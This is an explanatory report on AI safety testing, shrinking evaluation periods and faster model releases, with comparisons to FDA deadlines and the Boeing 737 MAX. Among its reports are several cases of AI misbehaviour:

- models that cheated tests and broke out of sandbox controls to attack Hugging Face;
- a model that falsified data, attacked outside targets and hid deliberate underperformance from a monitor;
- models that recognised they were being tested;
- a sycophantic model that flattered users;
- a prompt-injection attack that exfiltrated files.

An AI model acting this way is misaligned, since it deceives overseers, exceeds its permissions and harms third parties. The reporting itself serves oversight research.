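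Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. On a set of 60 biology questions, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses, but the developer has to make it for them. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound, since better instructions or tools might reveal more ability.

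Running the tests is the easiest part of safety testing to speed up. With enough chips, testers can ask thousands of short questions at once. They can also run many copies of a long task side by side, but each copy has to take its steps in order, so a task that takes an AI agent two days will still take two days with more chips.

Someone then has to read the results, because scores can mislead. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high. In a biology test, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models had worked out how many answers were correct from the words "single_true" in a label in the test's software. Other models can do much of this reading, but people still need to check their work. When OpenAI's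 researchers reviewed one set of apparent failures by hand, they found that most were disagreements between two automated judges.

If testers find a fault, engineers train the model further or add a safeguard. Testers then repeat earlier tests, because fixing one fault can bring back another. A serious fault can add weeks to this process, as it did when OpenAI spent another month training the model that became GPT-6.2 Astra.

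The table shows a hypothetical testing period in working days, assuming that each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | Usual computing | Ten times the computing | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | 10 | 10 | Experts' writing and review |
| Drawing out abilities | 6 | 4 | Deciding what to try next |
| Running tests | 12 | 3 | The longest single task |
| Reading results | 6 | 4 | Checks by people |
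| Fixing and retesting | 6 | 5 | Finding the cause of a fault |
| Total | 40 | 26 | |

Using ten times as much computing power shortens the testing period by only about a third. The company could save another ten days by building the tests before the model is ready, which leaves 16 working days, or just over three weeks. To finish in one week, it would have to drop some tests or run them earlier in development.

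### How long testers get

The best-known figures come from a Financial Times report of April 2025, summarized in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, as staff or for outside groups, said they now had days for work that would normally take months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, some had less than a week. Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a weaker version than the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

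The GPT-4 case shows that a few days can be too little time to find a dangerous ability, at least when testers do not know what to look for. But it is not a fair standard for every later model, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, and later teams could start from those. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT's success set off a race among its rivals.

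In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not report how many testers said so or which models they meant. Testers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit.

A shared token limit can restrict testing as much as a deadline. Suppose four testers share 2 million tokens a minute, and one of them wants to run 50 long tasks ten times each. If each attempt uses 20 million tokens, the tester can finish all 500 attempts in about two weeks with a quarter of the limit. In three days, the tester can make only 108 attempts, or about two per task. If the model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, the tester has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only a 19% chance in two.

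Developers seldom publish how long outsiders had to test a model. The table gives some of the periods that are public.

| Model | Tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Testers who spoke to the press | Six months | Financial Times report |
| o3 (April 2025) | Testers who spoke to the press | Under a week for some | Financial Times report |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
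| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | "Limited"; no length given | OpenAI's system card |

These figures are too few and too different to show a trend. METR's four weeks run from the day it got access to the day of release, while the three days for Apollo, a third-party evaluator, are the testing period itself. The two groups also tested for different things, METR for certain dangerous abilities in GPT-5 and Apollo for deception and sabotage. The best evidence that testing periods have shortened is still what testers say, and they have a reason to want more time.

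Because the testing period was short, AISI could not finish its tests of how well monitoring systems would catch Astra misbehaving while it worked as an agent. AISI knew that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but not how often Astra would succeed.

### Who decides whether testers get access

Third-party evaluators usually cannot insist on more time, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence led to both short testing periods and limited access. A company worried about a rival's launch can offer three days of testing, and an evaluator that refuses gets no access.

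Companies also influence what evaluators study and when they publish. In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but if OpenAI releases the model during that time, customers may start using it before they can read the findings.

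AISI's access to new models before their release was uneven in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested Astra before its release on September 3. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

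The main reason may have been the US government rather than haste at Anthropic. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and said it was working with the government to give others access. Later in September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The same policy would have allowed AISI to test Astra if American officials had finished testing it first.

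The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

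Competition may still have played a part. Both companies launched their new models on September 22, and if they had complied with the request, they launched without waiting for AISI. The institute could test the public versions afterwards, as any customer can. But customers cannot turn off the classifiers that block hacking, which the institute had been able to do when it tested Astra.

### How weak testing hides danger

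*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyzes how poor testing affects what a developer believes about the danger of its AI models. Each AI model has a true level of danger on a single scale, which nobody knows, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The paper assumes that tests never detect a level above the true one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

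The quality of the tests is their sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they detect danger at each level. If r is the same at every level, the chance of detecting that an AI model has passed a given threshold is

1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far the AI model's true level is above the threshold. Any test that covers a level between the two could reveal the crossing, so the chance grows with both the distance and the sensitivity. If r varies between levels, its total over that range replaces r × d.

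In an invented example, the threshold is level 5 and a new AI model's true level is 6. The table compares good testing with testing that a company has cut to a quarter of that sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting that the model has passed level 5 | 86% | 39% |
| Average estimate of its level | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Distance past the threshold before detection is 90% likely | 1.15 levels | 4.6 levels |
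| The same distance in time, if danger rises half a level a month | 2.3 months | 9.2 months |

The company with weaker tests will, on average, believe its model is still below the threshold. It may keep releasing more dangerous models for most of a year before it is likely to notice the mistake.

This formula has no separate term for competition, but Bova and colleagues argue that competition can keep r low by preventing companies from building up the resources for good tests. It can also stop companies from acting on a good estimate. The researchers add that while testing is voluntary, companies may avoid strong tests altogether, since finding a danger may force them to delay a product.

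Rapid progress makes safety testing less effective even if a company never cuts its testing budget. Suppose a company built its tests for earlier models, so their sensitivity is 2 up to danger level 5 but only 0.1 above it. If a new model's true level is 7, the tests have only an 18% chance of detecting anything above level 5. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers.

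A careful company can avoid part of this problem. When Astra scored 100% on the browser test, OpenAI could see that the test had become too easy. It classed the model at its highest level of hacking ability based on several tests and experts' attempts. A company can also assume the worst whenever its tests reach their limit. The formula shows what happens if a company takes its estimate at face value.

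Nobody has measured how much sensitivity a week of testing adds, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it will usually be hard. Hacking and biology also don't fit naturally on one scale. The formula can therefore help explain how cuts in testing lead to late warnings, but it can't be used to predict how late they will be.

### When a short period may be enough

With automated tests, testers can now do much more in a day than they could when OpenAI released GPT-4. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran the model through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 runs. At that rate, 100 runs would have had only a 16% chance of showing even one case. A tester with a slow connection could therefore learn less about rare behaviour in a month than Apollo did in three days.

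A company that releases a slightly better model every two months can also reuse tests from one model to the next and concentrate on what has changed. This works only while the old tests remain hard enough. For Astra, OpenAI retired two hacking tests that had become too easy and suspected that two of its four main tests of practical biology skills had too. A company that compares each version only with the last one may also miss a large change, because small gains compound. Five updates that each raise a model's score by 4% raise it by 22% in total.

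Testers can also start long before the final version is ready. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model can do damage during training or internal tests. Testers who have worked with a model for months may need only a few days at the end to check that later training has not changed the results. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of embedded evaluators on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access the company had promised.

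Hobbhahn's reason for earlier testing also makes the launch date less important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that long before a badly behaved model reaches customers, it could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. The risk also depends on how the company watches its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning a model over the internet.

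None of this justifies simply testing less. If the greatest danger comes before launch, companies have to test earlier and include their own safeguards in those tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had often not put safeguards in place for internal use. Astra was an exception, since it had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. Some dangers do begin at launch, because a criminal who wants help with an attack usually has to wait until the model is on sale.

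### When models recognise tests

Extra days of testing help little if the model behaves differently because it knows someone is testing it. Apollo found that Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the first setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was well aligned.

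More testing time would reduce random error, but not the error caused by a model recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.05%. A million more runs would make these measurements more precise, but no closer to 1%.

A model could also hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this without being told to. OpenAI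 wrote that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did.

Improving a test can help more than lengthening it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra carry out the next step of each in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in fewer than 10% of the tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

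A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes noticed real mistakes in it. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly decided that parts of a real system were simulated, and then attacked it.

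AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra, and published its full report 25 days after the release. On December 1, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a new, harder test that simulates a company network with no deliberately planted weakness. With their safeguards off, both models found a way through the network. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months, and OpenAI had already released its successor.

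## Whether faster release causes more harm

A company that launches AI products more often will have more failures, even if each launch is as safe as before. OpenAI and Anthropic launched 11 major models in 2025 and were on course for about 19 in 2026. If one launch in ten has a serious fault, the expected number of faulty launches rises from 1.1 to 1.9 a year, even if no tests are skipped. People often blame haste when a product fails soon after its launch, but products with long schedules fail too.

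To show that haste caused a particular harm, one has to compare what happened with what would probably have happened on a slower schedule. Three questions help:

- Would more time before launch have revealed the fault, or let engineers fix it?
- Did the company already know about the fault, or about others like it?
- Did a rival's plans influence the launch date?

If a company launched a product with a fault it already knew about, a later release would have helped only if managers had used the extra time to fix it. When a rushed release does cause harm, competition may still not be the reason for the rush if no rival influenced the date.

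### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week later OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers had made several changes to the model, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

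Before the launch, the automated tests gave good results, and a small trial mostly suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it decided to launch. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

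More time alone would probably not have prevented this, because a longer trial would have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery. A test for sycophancy might well have prevented it, and OpenAI had reason to build one, because staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, already had a section on sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

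OpenAI didn't mention a rival in its account. Competition may still have contributed in another way, since a company that competes for users has a reason to train its model for their approval and to trust a trial that measures that approval. This reason would have been just as strong on a slower schedule.

A lawsuit over the original launch of GPT-4o makes a more direct claim about speed. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had moved the launch to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. If so, Google's event influenced the release date. The parents would also have to show that longer testing would have changed how the model behaved in conversations many months later. The complaint gives only their side, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

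### Two product failures of 2026

In the last days of December 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, let people on the social network X edit pictures that others had posted by asking its chatbot, Grok. Users were soon telling Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 9, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

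A tester could have found this fault in minutes. xAI had also been warned in August 2025, when a journalist found that Grok's video tool would produce topless footage of a celebrity without being asked for nudity. So the main problem was that xAI had not decided to block such requests, which it could have done on any schedule. Google and OpenAI had both released better image editors in the previous weeks. Those releases gave xAI a motive to hurry, but that does not show that they influenced the date.

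British and European regulators opened investigations that January, and women whose photographs users had altered sued xAI, alleging that it had designed the tool unsafely. Investigations and complaints do not establish that xAI broke the law. But xAI did restrict the tool, which shows that it could have done so sooner.

Anthropic's developers said they built Cowork, an agent for office work, in about a week and a half, largely with the company's own coding agent. Anthropic released it to some subscribers as a research preview on January 12, 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document containing hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's private files to an attacker. The demonstration harmed nobody, but an attacker could have used the same method to steal contracts or accounts from a business that gave Cowork access to them.

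Security researcher Johann Rehberger had told Anthropic about this weakness in another Claude product the previous October, and PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Engineers had already had more than two months to fix the older product, so although a later launch would have given them more time, the schedule was at most part of the cause. AI coding tools may also have done more than competition to speed up Cowork's development.

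In all three cases, the company knew about the type of fault before the launch. This weakens haste as an explanation, though a hurried company may also put off repairs and ignore its testers' doubts.

### The Hugging Face incident

A later launch could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because it happened during OpenAI's internal tests of several models' hacking ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

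The models were mostly trying to cheat. Many of the test's tasks were extremely hard, and some may have had no solution, so the models looked for answers elsewhere. They also found ways to exchange messages, although most were supposed to work alone. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task and stopped, but others carried on.

OpenAI tested the models internally without the protections that its products have, partly to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it had since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, such monitoring covered most employees' use of coding agents but not these tests.

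A slower research programme might have helped by leaving more time to connect two earlier events. In late May, one team noticed models using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed within days. However, OpenAI blames poor escalation and missing safeguards, and does not link either to a rival or a deadline in its account.

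Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, better isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain a system much smarter than its builders. If he is right, some of the danger comes from how quickly companies train more capable models, whether or not they release them.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Measuring how often haste causes harm requires a record of many similar decisions, some hurried and some not, and their outcomes, rather than examples of individual failures. Such a record exists for drug regulation but not for AI.

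In 1992, Congress gave the FDA, the American drug regulator, deadlines of six months to review urgent new drugs and 12 months for most others, which Congress later cut to ten. Drug companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, and the agency risked losing this money if it missed the deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested this finding again over a longer period.

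They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no similar spike around the sixth month.

Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved under the new system. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, adjusting for disease, year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The drugs approved near a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. For example, if 5% of other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline would.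 Their odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high.

Withdrawals are rare, so the figure for them is very uncertain. The study's standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions.

| Study | Drugs studied | Hurried approvals | Later safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
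| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Last two months before a deadline | More boxed warnings, withdrawals and safety alerts |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Close to a deadline | 1.9 times the rate of safety events |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | Several review periods | No link with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
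| Cohen and colleagues | US and EU approvals over several decades | December, month-ends and the days before holidays | More reports of harm, including deaths |

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) published the main dissent, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which drew on an internal FDA database. Two of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, had already challenged the 2008 findings. The team thinks reviewers could not have foreseen these safety problems from the data they had, in which case reviewing the same data for longer would not have helped. But only 11 of the drugs in the study were withdrawn for safety reasons, so it could easily have missed a real effect on withdrawals.

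Another objection is that the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, while a doubtful one may keep them busy until the deadline. The doubtful drug would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed its review. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs with similar known characteristics, but they acknowledge that this cannot rule out differences they did not measure.

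*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly answers this objection by studying dates unrelated to a drug's difficulty. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect elsewhere. The December drugs were no more novel than others, but they had more reported harm. When regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year, they approved especially many in December, and the drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported harm.

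Reports of harm are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs receive more of them than rarely used ones. Still, the holiday pattern is hard to explain unless regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews. Cohen and colleagues estimate that this rushing causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, though they call the calculation rough.

However, a review can be fast without being hurried. The 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, whose abstract katheride reprints in full in *Hot Topics*, found that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*, the researchers suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety. Similarly, an AI company can reasonably launch a small update quickly if it passes every test. The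 danger comes from approving a doubtful product to meet a release date.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when staff decide what warnings to put on the label and whether to consult outside experts. FDA staff had told government inspectors that they were rushing labels. The drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an expert committee. AI companies make similar decisions just before a launch, when they set their filters, document a model's limits and decide how to respond to a tester's doubts.

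Congress, not a rival, set the FDA's deadlines, and the agency's reviewers had no product to sell. The drug studies are therefore evidence of how a fixed deadline affects careful people. Combined with the finding that scientists do worse work when they race, these studies make it likely that AI companies sometimes miss faults because of a launch date, but they cannot show how often this happens.

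### Schedule pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient rival, the A320neo, in 2010, and Boeing had responded with the MAX the following year.

The most detailed official inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It blames the crashes on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak supervision by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, rather than on any single cause. It also found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs, protect the development schedule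 and avoid slowing the production line, as quoted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*.

An independent committee set up by the US Department of Transportation was less critical, finding that the FAA's approval process was not fundamentally flawed and that officials had followed it with the MAX (summarized in Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*). But Aviation Today (2020) reported that the committee also wanted the FAA to address "potential undue pressure" on the people who check aircraft for approval, many of whom work for the manufacturer. The House staff, by contrast, argued that the rules needed repair if an aircraft that complied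 with them could crash twice in five months.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* called the finding about competition the report's most glaring error and complained that the staff had relied on general newspapers instead of the specialist press.

More time might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing spent more than five years developing the aircraft, and it had a warning during that time, when one of its test pilots took over ten seconds to respond to the new software in a simulator, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Boeing also had a reason to play down the software, because it wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators. A later delivery date would not have removed that incentive.

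So competition probably contributed to the crashes by encouraging Boeing to cut costs and withhold information, as well as by shortening its schedule. An AI company could respond to a rival in the same ways. If it did, a rule that only lengthened testing would leave much of the problem in place.

### The case for releasing early

Supporters of early release argue that waiting is also dangerous, first because real use reveals faults that testers miss. OpenAI's managers drew this lesson from the GPT-4o update, whose flattery became obvious within two days of the full launch. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while 5 million users with one conversation each will produce about 50 examples.

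This argument is good support for releasing a model to some people, but weaker support for releasing it to everybody. Those 5 million users are only 1% of the people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so a company could learn most of what it needs while exposing few of its users. The company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it measured whether they liked the answers.

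OpenAI's leaders have also argued for years that society adapts better to a series of modest steps than to one large one. If the public first meets a weak version of a technology, schools, courts and employers can adjust before a stronger one arrives, which they could not do if a laboratory kept its models secret until they were nearly perfect. This argument supports releasing early, but not necessarily often. A school that revises its rules once a year cannot adapt separately to 19 major models, and may be better off with fewer releases, further apart.

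Defenders also need capable tools. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argued that models skilled at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them much faster, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even after the breach of his own company, Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue said that AI safety would come from working in the open, with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

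Once a model is on general sale, attackers can use it too. Defenders gain most if they get it first and can fix the flaws they find, but when Anthropic gave selected defenders early access, they found far more flaws than anyone had time to fix. Delangue's argument is stronger where attackers already have a comparable tool, because withholding a model then mostly hurts defenders.

Finally, delay withholds benefits. A patient may need a drug that regulators are still reviewing, and a small company may need a better coding agent now. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the FDA's deadlines may have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval could leave the public better off despite the extra injuries. They could count the injuries but not the patients the drugs helped, and most accounts of AI failures have the same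 limitation.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

All these arguments are stronger when a company can correct its mistakes. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, a new model has a hidden fault that does $1 million of harm a day. Two more weeks of testing would have a 10% chance of revealing it, but would cost users $20 million in lost benefits.

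| | Hosted by the developer | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time the faulty version stays in use | 4 days | 2 years |
| Total harm | $4 million | $730 million |
| Expected harm that testing prevents | $0.4 million | $73 million |
| Benefits lost through delay | $20 million | $20 million |

Two more weeks of testing is not worth the cost for the hosted model but is well worth it for the downloadable weights, although the fault and the test are identical. The comparison assumes that users of the weights never install a corrected version. If most of them did so within a month, the harm would be closer to $30 million and the extra testing would no longer be worthwhile.

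A company cannot undo permanent harm by changing its model. xAI could change Grok, but it could not recall pictures that people had already saved. Airlines had been flying the Boeing 737 MAX for 17 months before a crash that killed 189 people revealed the fault, and the plane was still in service when a second one crashed. Learning from use works only if the first failure does little harm and the company acts on it before the next.

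Faster release is therefore most likely to worsen harms that take specialists and time to foresee and that nobody can reverse. Help with biological weapons is the clearest candidate, because testing for it requires experts and laboratory work, and a single failure could cause enormous harm. The same applies to publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Faster release probably also worsens faults that engineers know about and could fix in a few weeks, such as Cowork's, provided that the company would use the extra time to fix them.

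Release speed matters less for flattery, sexualised images and other faults that a company could find quickly if it wanted to. Such faults depend more on what managers choose to test and are willing to block. Subtle faults that appear only among millions of users may even surface sooner with an early, limited release.

Nobody has yet done a study of AI like the one Carpenter and colleagues did of drugs. A researcher would need to know how many days each model spent in testing and whether its developer had announced a release date beforehand, and would also need a consistent list of serious faults found after release. Developers have the first two but seldom publish them.

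## Attempts to slow the pace of release

Several AI developers have promised in writing to hold back a dangerous model until they can make it safe. A company that keeps this promise while its rivals release theirs may lose customers without making the public any safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their promises to account for this possibility.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own strict safeguards prevent less harm once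 a careless release elsewhere has raised the danger to everyone. Fortune (2025) pointed out that under its earlier policy, OpenAI would not release any model above "medium" risk.

In a hypothetical industry, every developer scores 8 out of 10 for its safeguards and follows OpenAI's rule. None can lower its score first, so they all stay at 8. If a newcomer without such a rule then releases a comparable model with a score of 3, the others may drop to 4. The rule stops careful companies from gradually lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it also lets them all drop almost to the level of the least careful developer. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions for doing so are met, and it may know little about a rival's safeguards.

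In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, the highest danger level. But on August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. The version of February 24, 2026 made this promise conditional. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, quotes the company as saying it would delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped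 alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The change came during a dispute with the Pentagon, but Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a source told news outlets the timing was unrelated.

A promise that holds only when a company is well ahead may not apply often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

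### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers build a verifiable way to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the proposal did not look like "a genuine call to slow down".

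The summer's hacking incidents made the idea of slowing development more popular. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours (Fortune, 2026).

By then, OpenAI had slowed some of its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

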